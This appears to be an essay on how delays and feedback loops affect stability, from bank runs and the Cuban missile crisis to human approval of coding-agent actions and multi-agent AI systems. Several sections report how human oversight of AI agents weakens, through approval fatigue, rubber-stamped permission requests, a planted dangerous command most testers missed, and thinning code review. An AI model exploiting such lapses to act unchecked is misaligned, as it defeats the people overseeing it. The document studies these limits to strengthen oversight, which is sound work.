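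These explanations are hard to separate completely. The start-ups' connections mattered because the companies used them to warn each other within minutes, by phone and on social media. In the loop, phones shorten the delay before each depositor reacts, while shared investors raise the gain because one warning moves many depositors at once. Either change makes a run grow faster, and seven runs are too few to measure how much each contributed.

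In his slides *Some historic perspective on the 2023 bank runs*, Rose (2024) reasons that if technology is the main problem, all banks may need stricter rules on how much cash they can raise quickly, but if the depositors are the problem, regulators can concentrate on banks with unusual customers. In either case, he thinks faster lending from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which provides emergency loans to banks, may be worthwhile. Faster lending would speed up the corrective response without slowing withdrawals.

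### Why suspending withdrawals can stop a run

The alternative is to slow withdrawals. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) makes the standard argument for doing so.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1, and 25 of them will need their money early. The bank keeps $25 in cash and lends $75. The loans will repay $90 if the bank waits, but only $37.50 if it has to sell them now. If only the 25 people withdraw, the other 75 later get $1.20 each. But if everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can raise only $62.50. It pays the first 62 people in the queue, and almost everyone behind them gets nothing. Anyone who expects a run therefore has a reason to join it, even though the loans are sound.

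If the bank always stops paying once $25 has gone out, it never has to sell the loans, so people who wait get $1.20 whatever the others do. They have no reason to join a run, so the rule prevents one without the bank ever having to use it.

This works well only if the bank knows how many people really need their money early. If 40 people do, a limit of $25 leaves 15 of them unable to pay their bills. Later economists also questioned whether a government would stick to the rule. It may allow more withdrawals when people urgently need cash, and depositors who expect this have a reason to run again.

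### Why an expected gate can start one

*Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014) concludes that the possibility of a suspension can cause a run that would not otherwise happen. Its model applies to banks and to money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw at any time. A gate is a rule that lets a fund stop withdrawals when its cash runs out.

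A hypothetical fund holds $1 from each of 100 investors. Twenty need their money on day 1, 40 on day 2 and 40 on day 3. The fund keeps $60 in cash and puts $40 into an investment that matures on day 3. On day 1, two in five investors learn that the investment is in doubt. It will pay either $1.10 or 60 cents per dollar invested, and they will find out which on day 2. Selling it early would bring in 50 cents.

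Without a gate, the informed investors who do not need cash on day 1 wait. If the news on day 2 is good, those who can stay until day 3 make a profit. If it is bad, they can still take out a full dollar each, because the fund can sell most of the investment to pay them. The 24 uninformed investors who stay until day 3 bear the loss and end up with 20 cents each.

A gate makes waiting risky. After bad news, 56 people try to withdraw on day 2, but the fund has only $40 in cash, so each of them has a 29 per cent chance of having to wait until day 3 and then getting 60 cents. They can avoid this by leaving on day 1, before anyone knows whether the news is bad. If money paid a day late is worth a fifth less to people who needed it on day 2, the informed investors in the model leave early unless the chance of good news is at least 79 per cent.

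The fund might want to promise never to use the gate, but the informed investors will not believe it, because once bad news arrives, closing the gate protects the 24 people who would otherwise bear the loss.

This is consistent with Diamond and Dybvig. In their example, the loans are sound and people run only because others might, so a guarantee that the loans will stay untouched removes the fear. In the fund, the investment may be bad, and the gate determines who is left holding it.

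The ICI, the US fund industry's trade body, replied in *“Preemptive Runs” and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees* that theory and practice can differ. US regulators adopted a rule in 2014 that allowed money market funds to use gates. Fear of the gates seems to have worsened heavy withdrawals in March 2020, and regulators abolished the gates in 2023.

### Time for someone to act

The US bank holiday of 1933 is probably the best-known pause that worked. Michigan had closed its banks that February, which helped to spread the panic because people in other states began to withdraw cash in case their own banks were next. On 6 March, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, so people had no open bank to withdraw from. The authorities used the following days to decide which banks were sound, and Congress passed a law to support them. Banks began to reopen on 13 March, and people brought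 much of their cash back. The calm can't be credited to the pause alone, since the support might have been enough by itself, but officials needed the time to arrange it.

Silicon Valley Bank's closure on a Friday gave officials a weekend to respond. On Sunday they announced that all its depositors, insured or not, would have access to their money on Monday, and they made the same promise to depositors at Signature, which they closed that day. First Republic's customers had the same weekend to think, but the promise did not cover them. They had withdrawn about 14 per cent of deposits on Friday, and on Monday they withdrew another 23 per cent. Many of them had apparently decided over the weekend that leaving was sensible.

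People cannot sell or withdraw early to avoid a pause they do not expect, but a government can rarely surprise them twice. Michigan's closure led depositors elsewhere to expect one. If people know the rule in advance, being caught by the pause has to harm them less than rushing to avoid it. Fifteen minutes without trading does little harm to most investors if they are confident they can sell afterwards, but a day without access to cash can leave a company unable to pay its staff.

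## Do people use the time that a delay gives them?

Knight Capital's staff had 89 minutes before the market opened to act on the e-mails about Power Peg, but did not. First Republic's customers had a weekend to think, and many apparently used it to decide to leave. The view that time to deliberate stabilises a system depends on people calming down or making better decisions when they have longer, and neither is certain.

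### Waiting to answer an unfair offer

Economists often study anger in bargaining with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Most people turn down very low offers, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount.

*Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010) tested whether a short wait changes how people respond to an offer. Grimm and Mengel put 168 students into pairs and gave each pair 10 euros to divide. Every responder saw the offer immediately. In half the pairs, the responder answered straight away and then filled in a questionnaire. In the other half, the questionnaire came first, which delayed the answer by about ten minutes. Responders who answered at once accepted none of the 1-euro offers and 16 per cent of the 2-euro offers. Those who waited accepted 66 and 75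 per cent respectively. Each version had only 42 responders, and most of these percentages are based on a few decisions, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The students spent the ten minutes filling in questionnaires and did not discuss the offer. Some answered questions about their favourite colour, some solved puzzles like those in intelligence tests, and some gave opinions on social justice. The type of questionnaire made no significant difference. Nobody gave the students new facts or advice either, so the experiment is stronger evidence for Madison's claim that feelings fade than for the value of deliberation.

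It is also unclear whether the students who waited decided better. Accepting earned them a euro or two, but people who are likely to reject insulting offers give others a reason to make better ones. Grimm and Mengel calculated that proposers would have earned the most by offering 5 euros to a responder who answered at once and 1 euro to one who waited. If proposers had known this, the delay would have cost responders money. It would still have made the outcome more stable in one sense, because fewer deals would have collapsed.

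A longer wait does not always have a larger effect. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, Schmitz, Roider and Oechssler (2015) tested a 24-hour delay, about 140 times as long, in a large internet experiment. The wait reduced rejections when people played for lottery tickets with several large prizes, but when they played for cash, rejections were more common from the start and remained so after a day. An earlier version of the paper, *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, reports that this difference was greatest among people with lower cognitive abilities.

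The lottery was meant to imitate high stakes, so the result is mildly encouraging for people who want delays before important decisions. But the two experiments together show that a delay's length is a poor predictor of its effect.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis gives advocates of delay a much more dramatic example. On Tuesday 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a US spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret while he and a group of advisers debated what to do, and announced a naval blockade the following Monday. On 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

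Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. On the first day, he seemed almost certain that the United States would bomb the missile sites. If his administration had had to act within 24 hours, he said in a television interview that December, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did."

The extra days brought new information as well as calm. For example, the Air Force told Kennedy that it could not promise to destroy every missile in a first strike, which made bombing much less attractive. This kind of delay is closer to what defenders of deliberation mean than a ten-minute questionnaire is.

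Historians are cautious about the lesson. Kennedy made his remark after the crisis had ended well, and nobody knows what an early strike would have led to. The recordings also show that his advisers did not come to support a peaceful settlement as time passed. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library who studied the tapes, argues that Kennedy repeatedly resisted advisers who wanted to use force. On 27 October, most of his advisers opposed exchanging US missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, but Kennedy privately offered to remove the missiles from Turkey. If Stern is right, the same delay under a different president might have ended in an attack.

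After a week of debate, the group still did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion. Former US officials learned this only decades later. While the group debated, Soviet crews were getting the missiles ready to fire. On 27 October, Soviet forces shot down a US plane over Cuba, and the captain of a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo. Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, later credited the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

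The crisis also provides an argument for faster communication. A long letter that Khrushchev sent on 26 October took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full, and during that time neither leader could respond to the other's latest position. Kennedy benefited from time to think, but slow messages left him less of it. Khrushchev had his final message read out on the radio so that it would arrive sooner, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link.

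### Move and wait

People can also learn to work around dead time. In the 1960s, engineers wanted to know whether someone on Earth could control a mechanical arm on the Moon, given that a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel there and back. William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, studied this in *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965) by having people operate a remote arm with a delay between their movements and what they saw.

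An operator who keeps correcting the arm's position will probably overshoot, like the reservoir operator. Ferrell's operators avoided this with a strategy he called "move and wait". They made a small movement, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next one.

Stopping works because the arm stays still while the picture catches up, so the operator has current information before the next movement. It also slows the task, since 12 movements with a 3-second delay mean about 36 seconds of waiting. The bathers who scald themselves in the shower could use the same strategy by turning the tap once and waiting for the temperature to change.

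This is good evidence that people can use a delay well if they know about it and can see the effect of each action. Many of Sterman's beer-game players failed to wait for deliveries they had already ordered, although the game's rules included the delay. Their shelves kept emptying meanwhile, which made doing nothing harder. Move and wait also depends on the situation not getting worse during the pause, so it suits an arm above a still table but not one reaching for a tool that is rolling towards the edge.

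Ferrell and his colleague Thomas Sheridan later proposed giving the remote machine a short goal, such as picking up a block, and letting it use its own sensors to handle the details. The operator then waits once per goal instead of once per movement. People do much the same when they give an AI agent a task and check the result.

### Approving by habit

People supervising a machine have less reason to check it when it is usually reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough checking, or to overlook a problem because the aid has not pointed it out. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Volunteers in a simulated flight task monitored gauges with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, volunteers using it missed the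 event more often than those without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though fully reliable gauges contradicted it.

Coding agents now provide data on a much larger scale. Many of them ask for permission before they run a command and wait for an answer with no fixed time limit, so a user can spend ten minutes investigating the command first.

Most users seem to spend far less time on a decision than a delay gives them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too.

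A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that developers check requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

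Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not destroy their own files. People who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Still, the testers would need to be several times as vigilant in real work to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

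The same users reject plans much more often, turning down 39 per cent of those the agent presents for approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A language model classified these decisions, so the percentages are approximate. A typical session had about four rounds, with around ten actions by the agent in each. Asking about every action would therefore interrupt the user about 40 times, compared with about four if the agent asked once per round.

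The 39 per cent suggests that people will use a pause when they understand the question and care about it. Users often reject a plan just because they want something else, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without any approvals. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes an earlier Anthropic study, new users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did it in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action (human in the loop) to stepping in when something goes wrong (human on the loop). These figures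 do not show whether users step in soon enough. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

Fatigue probably explains part of the change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, so a company should not treat it as evidence that users trust the agent. OpenAI says that fatigue and a lack of expertise lead users to approve commands they do not fully understand.

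Sometimes more time would not help, because the request leaves out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effects clear. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains, and more time would not help the user learn what that is unless they opened the file. These reports cover cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often approval works.

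Delay can also make a decision look more careful than it was. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes an experiment in which Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov asked 240 people to do office tasks with a chatbot that answered after two, nine or twenty seconds. People who got answers in two seconds rated them as less thoughtful and less useful. Many took the pause as a sign that the chatbot was thinking, although a longer delay did not mean it had done more work. The delay did not significantly change how often people sent prompts or copied the answers. A manager's slow approval may get similar undeserved credit, even if the request sat unread for most of that time.

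### The review queue

As agents produce more work, a reviewer's delay can grow even though each review takes the same time. Suppose one person reviews changes in the order they arrive. Changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and the reviewer can clear an average of μ an hour. The time each review takes is also random. (Strictly, the gaps between arrivals and the review times both follow exponential distributions.)

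In the long run, the number of changes in the system rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back. The chance of finding n + 1 changes is therefore λ/μ times the chance of finding n, which makes the average number λ/(μ − λ). Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time from a change's arrival to the decision:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

For a reviewer who can clear 10 changes an hour, this gives the following times.

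| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Time spent waiting for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The reviewer spends an average of six minutes on each change in every row. When nine changes arrive an hour, each takes five times as long to get through as when five arrive, but the reviewer spends no longer on it. The change spends the extra time waiting, and it may be out of date by the end because colleagues have altered the code around it.

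If agents raise the rate to 15 changes an hour, a single reviewer has to work faster or approve some changes unread. To keep the average delay at 12 minutes, the reviewer would have to be able to review 20 an hour, which leaves three minutes for each. Or the reviewer could keep spending six minutes on each of five changes and approve the other ten unread. A manager who looked only at the average delay would see no problem in either case.

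### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through such an increase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

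The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. In the queue model, a reviewer who started with five changes an hour would now get ten, and the backlog would keep growing.

The company avoided this mostly by changing what review meant.

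| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Since the total had tripled, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person's capacity for careful review seems to have been nearly fixed, so most of the extra pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person at all.

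The waiting times fit this explanation. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the final decision. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped human review.

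Thinner review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against the idea that the lost review time had been preventing many mistakes. Automated reviewers may have caught the mistakes instead, or the people who approved changes silently may never have caught many.

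But these measures would miss errors that nobody has noticed yet, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. The share of reversals can also fall because the total has grown. The number of reversals per developer did rise, though more slowly than output. He and his colleagues see their results as evidence against a sudden decline, but they don't rule out slower damage. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

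Some evidence suggests that reviewers pay more attention to AI-written code when they look at it. At this company, after the target was set, AI-written pull requests received about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the decision. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments than people's. Yet the agents' pull requests were merged sooner on average, possibly because developers gave the agents smaller and clearer tasks.

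Other projects show less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got AI-assisted changes approved faster than core members did, whereas core members got faster approval for work done without AI. A quick approval might be reasonable for a small correction, so speed alone is not proof of a mistake.

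*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that review rates depend heavily on who submits the code. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The median gap between these and AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. They therefore already worked with less review than others before they used these agents. In projects that were active throughout, their rate fell less, to about 40 per cent.

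Reviewers increasingly use AI to cope with the volume. Of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Interviews suggested that growing volume may have pushed teams towards AI review, but the results did not show that AI review solved the problem. A good summary can let a reviewer spend six minutes on the risky part of a change instead of working out what the change does. It can also bring back automation bias if the reviewer checks only the parts that the summary mentions.

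## Do AI agents create the same instability?

Letting AI agents act without approval speeds up work mainly by removing the wait for a person. A leading language model takes about ten seconds to write a 500-token instruction. If each instruction then takes twelve minutes to get through review, a ten-step job takes about two hours. A model that writes twice as fast would save less than a minute, while dropping the review would cut the job to under two minutes. High-frequency traders took people out of individual trades long ago and now compete over microseconds.

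Most corrections still can't be made in seconds. Suppose an error doubles with every step, and the reviewer approves each step without noticing the error. Under the gτ limit, someone outside the loop has about 18 minutes to respond if every step waits for review, but about 14 seconds if none does.

### Where the comparison with trading holds

The comparison with trading is strongest where agents react to each other's output or to the same information. One agent's message or price becomes another's input, so amplifying loops can form without anyone designing them. Agents built on the same model may also respond alike. Ten copies that make the same correction at once together have ten times the gain of one, as with the heating controllers that shared a room.

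The comparison with the 2010 crash is weaker when agents have to be stopped. All E-mini trades passed through one exchange, which could halt them together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts uses of agents by who governs them. An organisation can stop every agent it runs, but on a shared platform it cannot stop other organisations' agents, and on the open internet there is no central authority to stop them all. If one company pauses its agents while the rest carry on, the pause may do harm, as when individual trading firms stopped buying in 2010.

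Unlike a fallen share price, an agent's mistake, such as a deleted file or a misdirected e-mail, also rarely corrects itself.

### Two agents and one mobile network

Such loops could form in mobile networks, because an operator may run control programs from different suppliers that have no information about each other. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) tested two such programs on a working software base station with a simulated radio signal. The station had 51 blocks of capacity to share between two phones, each standing for a group of customers.

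One agent mainly protected the first group from delay. It raised that group's quota by two blocks if data took more than 18 milliseconds to arrive. The other agent saved energy by lowering the cap on total capacity by two blocks whenever less than 72 per cent of it was in use.

The energy and delay agents could trigger each other's actions. A larger quota left spare capacity, so the energy agent lowered the cap. This slowed the data, which led the delay agent to request a larger quota again. Each agent acted every five seconds, but the result of an action took about seven seconds to appear, so each acted again before it could see what its last action had done.

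Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran each of four set-ups five times, for six minutes at a time, with two bursts of heavy traffic. The swings below exclude the first 40 seconds of each run.

| Set-up | Swing in the cap (blocks) | Swing in the first group's quota (blocks) | First group missed its delay target | Second group missed its speed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, fixed quotas | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
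| Delay agent alone | 0 | 19.0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents | 8.4 | 10.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents and an arbiter | 0.4 | 1.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that the two agents together cause swings that neither causes alone, but their data only partly support this. The delay agent cannot control the cap, so its row was bound to show zero, and they never ran the energy agent alone. The first group's quota swung more with one agent than with two, and the second group did worse.

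The swings were also weak when the second burst of traffic arrived. In the five runs with both agents, the cap, which changes in steps of two blocks, moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks. With a seven-second delay, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's formula predicts swings of at least four blocks, which only one run reached. The formula assumes a gain above 1, so the real loop may have had too little gain to keep swinging.

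The arbiter is a small program that checks every change before it takes effect. It refuses a change if the quotas would no longer fit under the cap, or if the same setting has changed in the past eight seconds. The eight-second rule makes the agents "move and wait", like Ferrell's operators. But of 548 refusals, 537 came from the capacity check and only 11 from the eight-second rule. This suggests that the arbiter's effect came mainly from the fixed limit, though a few refusals at the right moment could matter a great deal.

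Fixed quotas with no agents protected the second group about as well as the arbiter did, and the first group somewhat better. So in this test the arbiter mostly removed a problem that the agents had caused. The first group missed its target most of the time in every set-up, largely because the simulated radio was slow and erratic.

Neither agent contained a language model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang chose simple fixed rules so that they could attribute any swings to the interaction between the agents. The experiment is evidence about loops between independent programs in general, but it did not test whether a language model would notice that its own actions were part of the problem.

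### Late fact-checking

Language models often state false things with confidence, so developers may have one agent check the claims of others. During the check, the other agents may build on a false claim. In *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Itkin (2026) asks whether a late check can itself destabilise the group, much as his delayed regulator did.

In the simplest version of the model, e(t) is the error in the group's answer in round t, and the checker subtracts a fraction α of the error from ℓ rounds earlier:

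e(t + 1) = e(t) − α e(t − ℓ)

The error shrinks to zero only if α is positive and below 2 sin(π/(4ℓ + 2)). With no delay, the upper limit is 2, the same as for the heating controller. It falls to 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two rounds and 0.28 with five.

In the full model, agents also move towards each other's answers, and a few of them always have the correct answer. Stronger links to these agents usually let the group tolerate a stronger check. But if the agents' messages to each other arrive as late as the check does, the combined influence of the messages and the check has to stay below a single limit.

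Itkin then tested the loop with language models. In each run, a group of agents estimated a number, such as a length or a date, over about 20 rounds. A separate program, which had the right answer, calculated a correction with α = 0.5 and suggested a new estimate to each agent. Itkin prompted the agents to follow the suggestions and their peers. The correction used either the latest estimate or the one from five rounds earlier. Each model answered each of eight questions three times under each delay.

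For five of the six models, the error varied more with the longer delay on all eight questions. For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the error was nearly five times as large. For the sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, the difference could be due to chance.

With a delay of five rounds, α = 0.5 is well above the limit of 0.28, so the suggestions would have produced growing swings even if the agents had copied them exactly. The experiment shows that language models can pass on the swings of a badly tuned controller, but not that they would create such swings when they check facts normally. The comparison is also exploratory, because Itkin had planned to count only runs in which the answers moved by a set amount, and that rule would leave no comparison for two of the models.

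A larger experiment in September 2026 was closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents debated 400 factual questions alongside four peers that always gave the same wrong answers. Another copy of the model checked the three agents' answers against a reference text and sent them notes based on either their latest answers or those from five rounds earlier. Itkin tested whether the delay made the share of wrong answers fluctuate more.

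The experiment could not settle this, mainly because the agents often declined to answer, which is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how one scores those replies, the delay could have made the fluctuations larger or smaller. The share of wrong answers differed little. On one set of 200 questions, it was 11.8 per cent without the delay and 11.1 per cent with it. On the other set, it was 7.8 per cent in both cases.

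Delays may do less harm in debates about facts than in reservoir control. A reservoir's level changes while the operator waits for a reading, but the capital of France stays the same throughout a debate, so a note that is five rounds old can still point to the right answer. A late correction can also push a numerical estimate past the true value, whereas an agent that already has the right answer to a factual question cannot overshoot it. Itkin points out that swings are still possible if something keeps pushing the agents towards error, as the four wrong peers did here.

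### The first offer wins

Speed may be an advantage for shopping agents, as it is for traders. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

The shopping agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first. In their least extreme case, GPT-4.1 hired the first contractor to reply 60 per cent of the time, 4.5 times as often as the third (13.3 per cent). The order of the search results made little difference to the strongest models. They seem able to compare options that arrive together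 but tend not to wait for later ones.

Accepting the first suitable offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but the agents did worse when they had more to choose from. With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them.

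In a market like this, a restaurant would gain more from replying a second sooner than from better food. Trading firms face a similar incentive when an exchange handles orders one at a time. A similar remedy might work here, with a shopping agent collecting offers for half a minute and then comparing them all. Since the strongest models treat items in a list fairly evenly, waiting might remove most of the bias toward fast replies, though nobody has tested this in this market.

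The experiment showed waste and unfairness more than instability. The agents did not learn from earlier sales or adapt over time, so it could not show whether competition for speed would escalate. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be more likely to wait.

### Simulated traders

Some economists have tested language models in market experiments originally designed for people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve, repeated a herding experiment that earlier researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. The traders act one at a time. Each gets a private clue about an asset's value and can see the earlier trades. A trader who ignores the clue and follows the others is herding.

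Four language models followed their own clues in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Between 0 and 9 per cent of the models' decisions, and about 20 per cent of the professionals', were part of an information cascade, in which traders respond to each other's trades and ignore their own clues. When the models did ignore their clues, they tended to trade against the trend, which would dampen a price movement.

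*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar result from a type of experiment in which human traders regularly produce price bubbles and crashes. When language models traded instead, prices usually stayed near the asset's underlying value. A few models produced mild bubbles, and GPT-3.5 pushed prices up without a clear crash.

These results suggest that language models might weaken the amplifying loop in which people buy because others are buying. But their behavior still depends on the type of loop. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in markets where traders' price forecasts influence the price. The price reached its equilibrium quickly, but oscillated on the way, in markets with a corrective loop, and approached it more slowly in markets with an amplifying loop. Human traders show a similar difference.

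Both studies also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's. Varied strategies can steady a market, because a seller needs a buyer who disagrees about the price. In March's simulations, too, a group learned more while its members still held different beliefs.

Language models may also act on their beliefs more consistently than people do. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that they show some familiar human biases, but their trades follow their stated expectations more closely. Many people who expect a price to fall delay selling or never sell. This inertia lowers the gain of a panic, so a trader who always acts on a forecast could make the market less stable, even if the forecast is slightly better. The paper also suggests that regulators could ask for steadying instructions in the agents' prompts. These would reduce the gain without slowing anyone down, provided that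 firms complied.

Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate clue, so their experiment could not test what happens when thousands of agents read the same misleading headline. Agents that ignore each other will still sell at the same time if they all draw the same conclusion from the same news. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that their study does not cover the risk from many firms using one model.

One variation of the experiment suggests this risk. The clues normally had neutral colours. When red marked good news and green marked bad, the models made very few sensible trades, even though the instructions explained the colours. The confusing colours misled models from three different companies in the same way. They might confuse a person too, but a trading floor full of people would probably not all make the same mistake at once.

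### One model, many agents

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyze shared mistakes mathematically. They start with a single agent, whose expected harm is the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and its reach. They then consider a fleet of agents built on the same model.

A fleet of agents that share a model can fail all at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and rarely more than 20. If every mistake comes from a flaw in the shared model, no agents fail on about 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is ten a day in both cases. A larger fleet would make the daily failure rate steadier only if the mistakes were independent.

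Faults can also spread from one agent to another. If each faulty agent passes its fault to an average of 0.8 others, one faulty agent leads to about five in total, including itself. If the average is above 1, the fault may spread through much of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into separate groups, or using models with different weaknesses, can limit the spread. Separation alone does not help against a flaw that every agent has from the start.

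Agents that defer to each other create another amplifying loop. Nagaraj and Lee show that deference multiplies the average harm, and that if agents defer more under stress, they can start to move together even if they share no fault. Hansen and Lee's results suggest that language models defer less than people do, at least in small trading experiments.

Nagaraj and Lee state that their numbers are illustrative and that fitting the model to real data is an open problem. They explain how a cascade among agents could happen but do not estimate how likely one is.

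They also make a much stronger claim, that no amount of monitoring can reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster. This assumes that a review cannot intercept an irreversible action, which may be realistic for a monitor that watches agents after they have started to act. But Oktenli's mechanism is designed to make that assumption false by making a system wait for authorisation before such an action. The argument is therefore a good reason to put the check before the action, rather than to give up on checks. For reversible harm, the speed of monitoring matters, and Nagaraj and Lee link it to a rule from signal processing that a monitor must take readings often enough to capture the changes it is tracking.

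Hansen and Lee cite a 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, on the risk that widespread use of AI will make firms' models more alike and their trades more correlated. The International Monetary Fund reported the same year that herding was among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quotes an earlier blog post by Bank of England staff, who warned that if several firms trade with models nobody can interpret, firms and supervisors will struggle to predict the effect on markets.

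These warnings are compatible with the finding that language models herd less than professionals. Herding is a response to other traders, whereas the regulators are mostly concerned that separate firms could reach the same decision independently. The warnings describe a plausible risk but do not measure it.

According to Hansen and Lee, Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in 2024 that AI will probably make crises more intense because it responds to shocks so quickly. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), Danielsson and Uthemann expected AI to take over increasingly important decisions "by stealth" because it is cheaper and performs better, even if the authorities would prefer to be cautious.

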